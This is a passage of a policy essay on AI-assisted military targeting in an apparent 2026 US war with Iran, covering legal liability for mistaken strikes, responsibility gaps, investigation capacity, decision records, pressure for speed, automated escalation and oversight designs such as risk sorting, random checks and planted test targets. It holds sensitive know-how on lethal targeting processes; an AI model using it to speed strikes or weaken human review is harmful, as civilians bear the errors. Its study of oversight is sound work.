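Suppose software labels a truck a launcher, an analyst confirms the label from a poor image, and American forces destroy the truck, which was actually carrying water. The analyst may be disciplined for carelessness, but criminal liability usually requires more than that. The International Criminal Court's statute makes it a war crime to direct attacks against civilians "intentionally". The Yugoslavia tribunal also accepted recklessness, meaning roughly that the attacker knew of a serious risk and ignored it. An analyst who honestly believed the truck was a launcher probably committed no crime under either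 standard.

The approver carries more responsibility because they had the authority to refuse, but they can also plead an honest mistake if the file looked sound. That defence is weaker if they approved hundreds of nominations without opening the evidence. A prosecutor could argue that the approver knew some nominations would be wrong and went ahead anyway. To prove it, the prosecutor would need to establish what the approver had opened and what they knew about the software's error rate.

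The commander who chose the pace and set the cut-offs may never have seen the file. Commanders are liable for unlawful attacks they order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they can also be guilty because of what their subordinates did. A prosecutor has to show that the commander had effective control over people who committed crimes, knew or should have known about them, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish the crimes.

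The knowledge requirement varies between courts. The International Criminal Court asks whether a military commander "should have known", which its judges have read as including a duty to find out. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether the commander had "reason to know", which its appeals judges held required information already available to the commander. This difference matters when software handles thousands of cases. If a commander orders random checks and learns that a tenth of nominations are wrong, he or she has clear notice of a problem. A commander who orders no checks has less notice and, under the tribunal's narrower standard, might be safer from prosecution as a result.

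Command responsibility also requires a crime by a subordinate. If the analyst and approver in the water-truck case both made honest mistakes, there may be no crime. Software is not a subordinate, because it cannot commit a crime or obey an order in the legal sense. A commander who designed a process that made the mistake likely could therefore escape this form of liability, although superiors could still punish the commander for neglect of duty.

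### The software maker and the state

Victims have rarely succeeded in suing the makers of American weapons. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of some passengers sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because American law does not allow such suits over combat operations. A company that knowingly hid a dangerous fault from the Pentagon might have a weaker defense, but a maker's main risk is losing contracts.

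The maker can also say other people are responsible, as Palantir did when it disclaimed responsibility for Maven's data. If the water truck's label came from an old database, a purchased model and a cut-off an officer had changed, each supplier could truthfully say its part had worked.

State responsibility avoids much of this difficulty. A state answers for violations by its armed forces and owes reparation for them, and a claimant does not have to identify the officer at fault. But the claimant still has to prove a violation and find a court with jurisdiction. States often pay without accepting liability. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice by paying $61.8 million for the Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal responsibility. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, it paid $4.5 million for the dead and injured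 and $28 million for the building.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper of that name. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that learns from experience may act on what it has learned since it left the factory. Neither its maker nor its user can then fully predict its behaviour, so nobody can fairly be blamed for what it does.

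Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, and argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible when an autonomous weapon chooses the target. The programmers may have warned that the system would sometimes choose wrongly. The commander did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

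One reply is that the commander chose to use an unpredictable weapon and can answer for that choice. Sparrow considered this and thought that holding the commander responsible became less fair as machines gained autonomy. Marcus Schulzke (2013) argued that responsibility can be shared among the people who design, authorise and restrict the weapon. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) compared weapons to bridges, which engineers build to an agreed standard of safety. They argued that if regulators set a reasonable standard and the weapon meets it, some deaths may be nobody's fault, and that this does not by itself make the weapon wrong to use.

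Simpson and Müller's reply is strongest if someone has set a standard and tested the weapon against it. The Pentagon has published no maximum error rate for Maven's nominations. A Senate bill by Elissa Slotkin would come close to setting a standard for some autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, the defence secretary could waive the bill's ban only if the weapon's error rate was no higher than a trained operator's.

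Sparrow's argument applies less directly to decision support, because a person approves each strike. But there can still be nobody to hold responsible if everyone involved had good reason to rely on somebody else. This happened without AI after the embassy bombing. The committee advising the Yugoslavia prosecutor wrote that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible because another agency had misinformed them. AI adds more points in the process where such reliance seems reasonable.

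The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that blame will fall on the wrong person than that it will disappear. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, much of the blame went to operators who had received confusing information from the machines they were supposed to control.

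An approver with 3.6 seconds per decision is an obvious candidate for this role. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI on "the human operator and the chain of command", naming the operator first. Under a bill by Senator Adam Schiff, a commander would instead be named in advance as accountable for each engagement or "class of engagements". That would move responsibility up to someone with the power to change the staffing or the pace.

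Past cases support Elish only in part. The CIA dismissed one mid-level officer over the embassy bombing and reprimanded six other employees, some of them managers. After the 2015 strike on the hospital in Kunduz, the American military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but prosecuted none of them, taking the view that war crimes generally require intent. Blame reached well beyond the last person to act, and in the embassy case the aircrew escaped it. But each inquiry concerned a single notorious strike, and investigators had time to trace its causes.

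### How many strikes investigators can examine

Investigations, like reviews, have limited capacity. The Kunduz inquiry took three generals and more than a dozen specialists, who interviewed more than 65 people, and no armed force could repeat that effort for thousands of strikes.

The table assumes that a much simpler inquiry takes one person ten working days, and applies that figure to the 13,000 targets American forces struck in Iran. The 200 and 20 people are roughly the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff before and after Hegseth's cuts, and the one person is what remained of Central Command's team. Many of these people did other work, so the table's figures are optimistic.

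| Strikes examined | Work in person-days | 200 people | 20 people | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (130 strikes) | 1,300 | 7 days | 13 weeks | 5 years |
| 1 in 20 (650 strikes) | 6,500 | 6.5 weeks | 65 weeks | 25 years |
| All 13,000 | 130,000 | 2.5 years | 25 years | 500 years |

Investigators would have faced the same limit during the war. American forces struck about 340 targets a day, so examining one strike in 100 would have meant opening three or four inquiries a day. Keeping up would have taken about 34 people. A team of 20 could have closed two inquiries a day and would have had a backlog of more than 50 after the 38 days.

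The law requires states to investigate possible war crimes, but not every strike. American policy also calls for assessing reports of civilian harm. Some harm may never be reported, because a strike on a family in a remote village may leave nobody able to file a claim, whereas a strike on a school attracts reporters. Investigators who work only from reports will therefore have a poor idea of how often the system fails. Examining 130 strikes chosen at random, in addition to the notorious ones, would give a rough estimate. If 2 per cent of strikes hit the wrong target, a sample of that size would probably include two or three of them.

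The legal and policy framework of the American programme for reducing and responding to civilian harm remains in place on paper despite the cuts, according to Just Security. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep an office for this work. None of the Senate bills provides for post-strike reviews or investigations of harm to which AI contributed.

### Records that would let an inquiry rebuild a decision

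With so few investigators, it matters a lot how quickly each can find out what happened. Someone examining the water-truck strike months later would need to know what the staff could have known that day, and the databases may have changed since then.

| Record | What it would help an inquiry establish |
|---|---|
| One case number from nomination to damage assessment | Which decisions concerned this target, even if the commander approved it in a list of 500 |
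| Each source, with the dates of collection and last check | Whether the evidence was out of date |
| Reports that the software found but left out of its summary | Whether a warning existed that the approver never saw |
| Model version, cut-offs and the exact output | Whether a shared fault affected other strikes |
| The approver's screen, the files opened and the time spent on each | Whether the approver had a real chance to notice the error |
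| The estimate of civilian harm, legal advice and any objections | Whether somebody made the proportionality judgment, and on what facts |
| Rechecks, warnings and attempts to cancel, with times | Whether anyone learned of the mistake before impact |

Most of these records are much smaller than the drone video that armed forces already keep, and software could create them automatically. The exact output should be saved because investigators may be unable to reproduce it. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and the Pentagon may have replaced the model by the time an inquiry begins. A copy of the screen should also be saved because a live map will show newer data by then.

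Logs of which files people opened may not show how carefully they reviewed a case. An officer who knows that investigators will count clicks may open every file without reading any, and an approver who opened only the summary may have spent an hour discussing the case with an analyst. Investigators who can interview only a few people could still use the logs to decide whom to interview and what to ask.

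The bills in Congress would keep some of this. Kelly's would require the Pentagon to retain records of targeting decisions, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI. Just Security finds that the bills give little guidance on which information an inquiry would need. The Senate's defence bill would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Maven correctly passed on an old database entry and an approver accepted it, officials could decide that no system had failed, and the strike might never enter the repository.

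## Whether an enemy's speed forces human review to shrink

When asked to review targets more carefully, armed forces often reply that the enemy will not wait. If speed decides wars, a staff that spends five minutes on each target will lose to one that spends five seconds, and a rule requiring the five minutes will not last long once fighting starts.

### The case for speed, step by step

The argument begins with moving targets. If a missile launcher stays in the open for forty minutes, a kill chain that takes forty-one will miss it. Information also goes out of date, so the side that decides faster acts on a more accurate picture while its opponent reacts to a situation that has already changed. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, popularised this idea in the 1970s and 1980s. O'Connor reports that Admiral Cooper made a similar point in March, saying that AI helped American leaders make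 "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

Rivals are automating too. Ross Coffman, a retired general and former deputy head of the US Army's Futures Command, said that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran want AI to replace people in the kill chain. In an interview with Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, he gave the example of a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically. The conclusion drawn from this is that a force that keeps slow review will lose. Annett, in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, expects differences in decision-making ability and speed to be decisive.

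Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memo that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Imperfect alignment means an AI system does not quite do what its users intend. But much of the memo concerns how quickly the Pentagon adopts AI. Under the memo (Department of War, 2026), officials rank AI projects "by speed and impact" and report progress every month. A force could adopt AI quickly and still spend an hour reviewing each strike.

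The first step of the argument is sound, but it applies only to moving targets. The second is weaker than it looks, because the freshness of information depends mainly on when someone last looked at the target. The database entry for the school in Minab was years old, and a slower review that included a recent image would have given the approver fresher information than the fast one did.

Coffman's claim about rivals may well be right, but he named no particular system. A weapon that fires at whatever moves could endanger nearby soldiers, who might need an equally fast defence, but that would not mean their headquarters must choose buildings to bomb any faster. That conclusion also depends on the assumptions that review is what slows a force down and that hitting more targets brings it closer to winning.

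### Warnings that reach the cockpit in seconds

Faster data can save lives without anyone reviewing strikes less carefully. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators in May that on the first day of the Iran war, which the US calls Epic Fury, his staff realised Iranian defences were endangering Reaper drones and other aircraft. People needed 20 to 30 minutes to get top-secret intelligence about a threat to a crew. A team of nine used AI "bots" to convert the data to a lower classification and deliver it in two to three seconds, according to C4ISRNET's *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026).

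A drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 100 to 150 kilometres in the time the old process took, and at most 250 metres in the time the new one takes. Conley said data showed the tool had saved "a lot of aircraft" in 60 days, but he gave no number. Iran still reportedly destroyed about 24 Reapers. The Air Force also lost three F-15 fighters to friendly fire over Kuwait, and faster warnings about Iranian weapons would not have prevented those losses.

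The gain is probably real, but it was in passing on warnings, not in deciding to attack. Conley's team moved people from in the loop to on the loop for that task. A false alarm usually makes a crew take a detour, while a mistaken approval of a strike can kill a family.

Time saved in finding a target and passing on the data can go to human review. Suppose a launcher will be exposed for 40 minutes, the staff need 25 minutes to find it and pass on the data, and a missile needs 10 to arrive. That leaves 5 minutes for review. If software cuts the 25 minutes to 10, the commander can give reviewers 20 minutes, strike 15 minutes earlier, or have the same staff pursue more launchers. In the Iran war, commanders seem to have been pushed towards more targets. In RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist at the institute, said that the faster tempo put commanders under "greater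 pressure to create targets more quickly".

### Who sets the clock

How much time a force can give its reviewers depends largely on who sets the deadline.

| | Incoming missile | Mobile launcher | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the deadline | The attacker | The launcher's crew | The force planning the strike |
| Likely cost of ten more minutes | The missile lands | The launcher may fire or escape | Usually none |
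| When people can do most of the checking | Before the attack | Partly before, partly on the case | On the case |

The case for speed is strongest in missile defence. Suppose radar detects 20 missiles four minutes from impact, and interceptors must launch at least 90 seconds before impact to work. The crew has 150 seconds, so one person approving each missile in turn would have seven and a half seconds for each. No reform of the headquarters could change that. People have to do most of their checking in advance, by deciding which speeds, directions and areas the system may treat as hostile and by making sure it can recognise friendly aircraft. Failures in this preparation affected the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003. When a single unclear track appears and no wider attack is under way, however, defenders may have more time than the automatic mode assumes.

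When the targets are fixed sites, the attacker sets the pace. In July 2026, after a ceasefire collapsed, American forces bombed targets around the Strait of Hormuz for two weeks. President Trump approved a strike plan every afternoon and the military carried it out within hours, according to Axios' *Trump ordered military not to conduct strikes in Iran Friday* (2026). On Friday 24 July he withheld approval and the strikes stopped. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) reports that Iranian authorities counted attacks on 95 locations in Hormozgan province in ten days of that campaign. That is fewer than ten locations a day, so an extra hour of checking for each would have taken one analyst about ten hours a day.

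Surprise is the main exception. The attack on 28 February killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in its opening hours, and a warning might have let him escape. But a commander who needs surprise against leaders and air defences can still wait until the third day to strike buildings whose use is in doubt. The enemy may empty a building once the war begins, but a commander should usually accept that risk if the building might be a school.

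Dynamic targeting falls in between. The launcher's crew decides how long it stays exposed, while the force hunting it decides how many launchers to pursue and how many people to assign to them. The harm from letting one escape also varies. A launcher about to fire on a city justifies a quicker decision than an empty one driving back to its shed, and a single time limit for all mobile targets would not reflect that difference.

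### Is review the slowest step?

A kill chain can complete cases only as fast as its slowest step. Suppose software can nominate 5,000 targets a day, reviewers can check 1,500, aircraft and missile crews can strike 400, and analysts can assess the damage from 250. The force will strike 400 a day. If reviewers are selective about what they check, they can spend more than three times as long on each case without reducing the number of strikes, unless some targets escape in the meantime. Shortening reviews would only lengthen the list of approved targets waiting to be struck.

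The American figures from Iran suggest a gap of this sort. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration that AI helped the military hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, Schogol reports. If his figure counts the same strikes as the other published totals, the pace was about 1,000 on the first day and then roughly 330 a day until the campaign paused. Maven can reportedly process 5,000 targets a day. It is unclear from the totals alone whether review, weapons or a shortage of worthwhile targets kept the daily number of strikes so far below that.

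Accounts from July describe concerns about dwindling weapons stocks and targets. *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) cites two sources who told Axios that Cooper advised stopping the bombing around the strait because the designated targets were mostly exhausted. He also noted that about a fifth of the targets designated for the main campaign had not been struck. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned of a shortage of air-defence interceptors. *Vance, Caine warn Trump against Iran escalation as US pauses air strikes* (Aris, 2026) relays CNN reporting that Caine and Vice President JD Vance also feared running down munitions stocks. These accounts rely mostly on anonymous sources, but none mentions slow approval as the problem.

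Of the slow steps, damage assessment may matter most for learning. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. If a force strikes 400 targets a day and assesses 250, its backlog grows by 150 a day and it learns of its mistakes later and later.

Review could well be the slowest step in another war. If an enemy sent hundreds of launchers and vehicles into the open at once, and the defender had plenty of weapons, the defender would miss more targets with every minute of review. The Iran campaign is a poor test of that situation because the attacker faced a much weaker air defence and had years of prepared target files.

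### Fast strikes and a war that did not end

Cooper told the Senate in May that his forces had "achieved our military objectives" in less than 40 days. According to the Department of War's *Centcom Commander Says Epic Fury Crippled Iran, Enhanced Military Partnerships*, he said the campaign had destroyed 90 per cent of Iran's defence industry and that Iran could no longer launch missiles on its earlier scale. He also rejected reports that American intelligence believed Iran had kept most of its missile capacity, according to Medill, a student news service at Northwestern University.

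The war's critics mostly accept that the strikes did great damage but dispute what it achieved. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found in April that Iran could still hit Israel, American bases and ships in the strait after the main campaign. A memorandum in June lasted about three weeks before Iran began attacking commercial ships. O'Connor reports that in late November Iran was still striking American forces and the few tankers that tried to pass the strait. Schmitt wrote that month in *The Iran War* (2026) that the United States had won nearly every engagement but was losing the war.

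A navy and missile force that has lost nine-tenths of its industry may still be able to threaten enough tankers to close a strait, since shipping companies will not send crews through if even a few ships are likely to be hit. Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury* concludes that the campaign "destroys a great deal and settles little". It argues that the deeper fault lay in the war's purpose, which moved from regime change to missiles, the navy and nuclear weapons, and then to reopening a strait that had been open before the war.

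The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn't Win the War* judges the outcome less harshly. It argues that Tehran is losing in the long run and that Washington should aim to keep Iran weaker than it was in 2023, because final victory is unattainable. By contrast, *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, July 2026) said that Iran was dictating the terms of peace.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, plausibly blames the US Air Force's obsession with tempo for the strike on the school in Minab and others like it. He attributes the wider failure to strategic air power, which he thinks failed again even with AI's help. Slower targeting alone would not have prevented that failure, because it would not have settled what the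 war was for. Small Wars Journal's *Strategic Attack on Iran* (2026) summarises the more moderate view that airpower alone is unlikely to bring victory but can help a wider strategy.

The United States had the faster kill chain in the Iran war and did not get the settlement it wanted. That undercuts the claim that a force must give up review to win, though it doesn't prove that speed is useless. Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, who credits AI with operational gains in Iran, argued in November for The Washington Institute that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation.

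### When both sides automate

Speed can also start fights that neither side wants. Suppose one country sets its air-defence batteries to fire on any drone that comes within 20 kilometres, and its neighbour sets its drones to attack any radar that locks onto them. A drone strays off course and a radar locks onto it. The drone attacks the radar, and other batteries treat the attack as the start of a raid and fire on every drone in range. Each system has worked as programmed, and the exchange may be over before an officer can check whether the first drone had strayed by accident.

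A person can consider what the other side is probably trying to do. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. But people misread intentions too, as the crew of the Vincennes did. The Iran war escalated without machines having to react to each other, through decisions that leaders made over days and weeks.

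There is little evidence about automated escalation. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. One game can show that this is possible, but not how likely it is.

Writers often compare the danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the American market regulators' report that September, a fund used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts. The program set its selling rate by recent trading volume, without regard to price. High-speed traders' programs began passing contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, and the fund's program sold faster in response. In one 14-second stretch, the high-speed traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in under five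 minutes.

The feedback is similar, since each program treated the others' reactions as new information about the world. In the crash, the exchange automatically halted trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. In war, no higher authority can stop both armies at once, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. But missiles take minutes to arrive and their supply is limited, so a military spiral would usually develop more slowly than a market one. That leaves some room for a pause if commanders have planned for it, for instance by letting a battery shoot down whatever attacks it but requiring a person to approve any strike on the place the attack came from.

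### Could rivals check each other's restraint?

Two countries might agree that people must approve such strikes, but they would struggle to verify compliance. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a drone's software requires approval, and an update can remove that requirement within hours. An inspector who read the code would learn military secrets and could vouch only for that version. Watching the weapons in use helps a little. If a battery on one officer's authority attacks 20 separate targets in three seconds, nobody approved them one by one, but a slower pace does not prove that someone approved each target.

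Cryptography could make records harder to falsify. Each day a force could give a neutral body a short code computed from its decision logs. After an incident, the force would release the logs, and any change made since it submitted the code would produce a different code. This would not show that the logs were originally accurate or complete, and a country at war might refuse to release them.

Rules about visible conduct are easier to enforce. In a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at each other's ships. A crew could see a breach directly. A modern version might keep armed drones a set distance from the other side's radars. Countries sometimes accept limits they cannot verify when the limits suit them anyway. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions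 to use nuclear weapons, but they did not provide for inspections. A rule requiring a recent image before any strike on a fixed site would need even less trust, because an army that follows it usually gives up no advantage to a rival that does not.

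## Ways to organise command and oversight for high volume

A headquarters that requires a recent image before striking a fixed site still has to decide who will look at the image, for how long, and what happens if nobody reviews it in time. Armed forces already use some arrangements for this and could borrow others from airports, car factories and software companies. Human attention is scarce in all these settings, and most of the arrangements give some cases more of it by giving others less.

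### Approving kinds of target in advance

A commander can make the hardest decisions before the cases arrive. An order might let staff strike missile launchers in one valley until 18:00, provided they expect no civilian deaths, and tell them to refer everything else upwards. Staff then only have to check that each case falls within the limits. The commander can spend a day setting those limits with lawyers and analysts, instead of a few seconds on each case.

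Armed forces already authorise some targeting decisions in advance. Air-defence crews work under rules that specify which tracks they may treat as hostile. The reported Israeli order that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike was another advance authorisation, and it shows that the method protects civilians only as well as its limits do. A limit on each strike also does not cap the total. If a commander allows one expected death per strike and the staff make 300 strikes, the commander has accepted 300 expected deaths, perhaps without seeing that number. A second limit, on expected deaths per day, would return the decision to the commander once the total reached it.

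Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to extend this approach to machines. Diplomats and campaigners often call for "meaningful human control", which the chapter defines as direct oversight by a person who can intervene. Hepworth and colleagues object that such control needs a steady radio link, which an enemy can jam, and gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful. They prefer mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of a task and subordinates decide how to do it. Kate Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, compared a commander's orders under this model to advance directives, in which patients state which treatments they would accept.

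In the chapter's fictional example, a robot vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander picks one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent. A fallen tree then blocks the route, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves this afterwards.

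Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is, since waiting beside the tree could have killed the soldier. For a strike, the default should usually be to wait. If a bus pulls up beside a launcher just as a drone loses its link, the drone should hold fire, because the staff can look for the launcher again. A commander could write that rule into the order, but the drone would then have much less of the initiative the proposal is meant to give it. Engineers would also have to put the commander's intent into a form a machine can follow, which the chapter leaves to future research.

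### Two operations against Iran

RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary by Burak Oktenli, argues for making decisions early by comparing two American operations. On the night of 21 June 2025, in Operation Midnight Hammer, seven B-2 bombers attacked the Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz. They dropped 14 bombs of 30,000 pounds each in about 25 minutes, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site, Isfahan. Planners had decided beforehand whether to attack Fordow, which weapon to use and how many to drop, so the lead pilot there did not have to. Engineers had also spent years testing the bomb against deeply buried targets.

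Oktenli contrasts this with the first day of Epic Fury in February 2026, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, including the school in Minab. He argues that the faster process did not require anyone to ask whether nine-year-old data were still accurate. He accepts that three closely watched nuclear sites were an easier problem and that no force can script every operation. He concludes only that operations at any tempo should include a step, open to inspection by others, where someone uses their authority and confirms that the data are current.

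The requirement is sensible, but the comparison gives it little support. Even if planners got one target in 50 wrong, they would get three out of three right 94 per cent of the time. The school is also a poor argument for deciding early, because its file was correct when analysts prepared it years before the war.

Conditions can always change after an authorisation, but faster for some targets than for others. An enrichment plant inside a mountain, for example, is unlikely to change use. Suppose 2 per cent of the buildings on a target list change use each year. After nine years without rechecks, about 17 per cent of the entries will be wrong, or 170 in a list of 1,000. If staff recheck every entry in the month before an attack, fewer than two will be wrong.

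Advance authorisations need to expire. An order to strike launchers might last six hours, while approval to strike a warehouse might lapse unless someone has seen an image of it from the past two days. The commander can also attach conditions that cancel the approval, such as a bus coming within 200 metres of the target. Setting these limits adds work, and a commander who attaches enough conditions ends up reviewing cases one by one again.

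### Giving dangerous cases more time

A staff can also decide which cases deserve the most attention. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 nominations an hour and sorts them by how much harm a mistake would do:

| Group | Cases per hour | Review time each | Person-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, such as an occupied building | 50 | 10 minutes | 500 |
| Medium risk, such as a lorry on a road | 250 | 2 minutes | 500 |
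| Low risk, such as a radar in open desert | 700 | 15 seconds | 175 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 1,175 |

The work would occupy about 20 people continuously, or 25 at 80 per cent load, which leaves some slack for sudden rushes. If 20 people divided their time equally among the cases, each case would get 72 seconds, so sorting requires almost no extra labour.

Some invented numbers illustrate what it protects. Suppose that a tenth of the nominations in each group are wrong, and that reviewers catch 20 per cent of the errors when they have 15 seconds, 50 per cent in 72 seconds, 60 per cent in two minutes and 90 per cent in ten minutes. Suppose also that a wrong strike kills an average of 20 civilians in the high-risk group, four in the medium-risk group and 0.1 in the low-risk group.

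| | Equal time | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals per hour, high risk | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong approvals per hour, medium risk | 12.5 | 10 |
| Wrong approvals per hour, low risk | 35 | 56 |
| All wrong approvals per hour | 50 | 66.5 |
| Expected civilian deaths per hour | 104 | 56 |

Sorting nearly halves the deaths but raises the number of wrong strikes by a third, so a commander who judged the staff by its error rate would conclude that sorting had made things worse.

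The weak point is the sorting, whether a person or a program does it. If one in 50 of the cases sorted as low-risk is actually high-risk, 14 dangerous cases an hour get only 15 seconds of review each, which adds about 22 deaths an hour on the same assumptions. The danger is greatest when the same program nominates and sorts the targets, because a program that mistakes a school for a barracks will probably also report that no civilians are nearby.

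Simple rules that rely on other evidence are safer. A headquarters could treat a case as high risk if the newest image is more than a month old, if any building is within the blast radius, or if all the evidence comes from one source. The rule on image age would have picked out the Minab file. The headquarters could also move a few low-risk cases at random into the high-risk group to measure how often the sorting goes wrong. Reviewing 1 per cent of them this way, or seven an hour, would take 70 person-minutes each hour.

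American forces already sort targets to some extent, since the expected civilian harm determines how senior the approver must be. The draft defence bill in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would also make the Pentagon set criteria for sorting AI systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and consequences. Those criteria would help decide which software needs the strictest testing, but staff would still have to sort the targets themselves, because a system such as Maven handles both a radar in the desert and an occupied building.

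### Random checks and planted mistakes

Sorting rules and quick reviews both need testing against the truth. If a share p of cases is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all correct is

(1 − p)^n

If the error rate is 2 per cent, the chance that a random sample contains no errors falls below 5 per cent once the sample reaches 149 cases. A team that checks 149 random cases and finds every one correct can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 2 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes 299 correct cases. These numbers hardly depend on how many strikes the force makes, so the share of strikes the team needs to check falls as volume rises.

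A good headquarters can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 1 per cent, it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting 149 correct cases in a row. Allowing one error raises the required sample to 236 cases. The result applies only to the period and software version that the team sampled, so the count has to start again after a major change.

The commander should set the maximum acceptable error rate before seeing the results of an accuracy check. Even if the Israeli army's reported check of a sample of Lavender's output was perfectly accurate, the army still had to decide whether one wrong name in ten was acceptable.

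Random checks find errors in the cases, and planted false targets measure how many errors reviewers catch. Airport software similarly adds images of guns and bombs to X-rays of real bags, then shows screeners whether they missed one. In a headquarters, a small team could plant ten false nominations an hour among 1,000. If reviewers caught 60 of the first 100, the true catch rate would probably be between 50 and 70 per cent.

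Planting false targets may also make reviewers more alert, since people seem to check less carefully when errors are rare. But the false targets have to resemble the mistakes the software makes. One with a cow in the picture would test only whether reviewers are paying any attention. A more useful one would have a good picture, a plausible summary and a location that an old map supports. Because someone might strike a planted target, the software would have to block any order against one, even after approval. The team should also never put false entries into the real database, where another headquarters might find them.

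It is unclear whether any armed force plants false targets in live operations. The nearest published practice is the 18th Airborne Corps' quarterly checkup of Maven. According to AFCEA, the corps compares each result with a baseline that goes back to 2020. This tests the system over time, but analysts are likely to take more care while observers watch them. The software may also change more often than the corps tests it. The House draft sets a goal of putting new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release.

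Reviewers' catch rates would also be useful outside the headquarters. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for lawmakers to ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and civilian protection. Officials could report a catch rate to Congress without revealing any targets.

### A second opinion

Two reviewers who each catch 60 per cent of errors together catch 84 per cent if their mistakes are independent. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval, relaxes, and catches only a quarter of the errors the first one missed, the total falls to 70 per cent. The second reviewer should therefore work without knowing the first one's answer.

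Adding a second reviewer doubles the labour or halves the time each person has. Suppose one reviewer with 72 seconds catches 60 per cent of errors. Two reviewers with 36 seconds each will do better only if each catches more than about 37 per cent. A second reviewer also stops more sound strikes. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound nominations and either can block a strike, almost 10 per cent of sound nominations will be rejected. A headquarters would therefore do best to use second reviewers mainly for high-risk cases.

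Large staffs used to provide some of this checking without anyone planning it. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its decision. Replacing 2,000 people with 20 removes many chances to object. But large staffs can also miss errors, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy showed.

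A second reviewer is most useful when given different evidence or a different question from the first. The first reviewer might ask whether the target file supports the strike, and the second could receive only the coordinates and ask what is there now. Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* cites Reuters' finding that the Minab school had a public website with photographs of its pupils. A reviewer who started from the location might have found that website, which a reviewer working from the target file had no reason to look for.

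Software could make this second search on every case, which no staff could do by hand. Two similar models may miss the same things, so the program doing the second search should look for evidence that the first one did not use. It will still miss places that leave few traces online, such as a village clinic, and staff who get used to searches that find no problem may stop checking for themselves.

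### Limiting nominations

Instead of stretching its reviewers, a headquarters can limit how many cases reach them:

maximum nominations per hour = 60 × R × u / m

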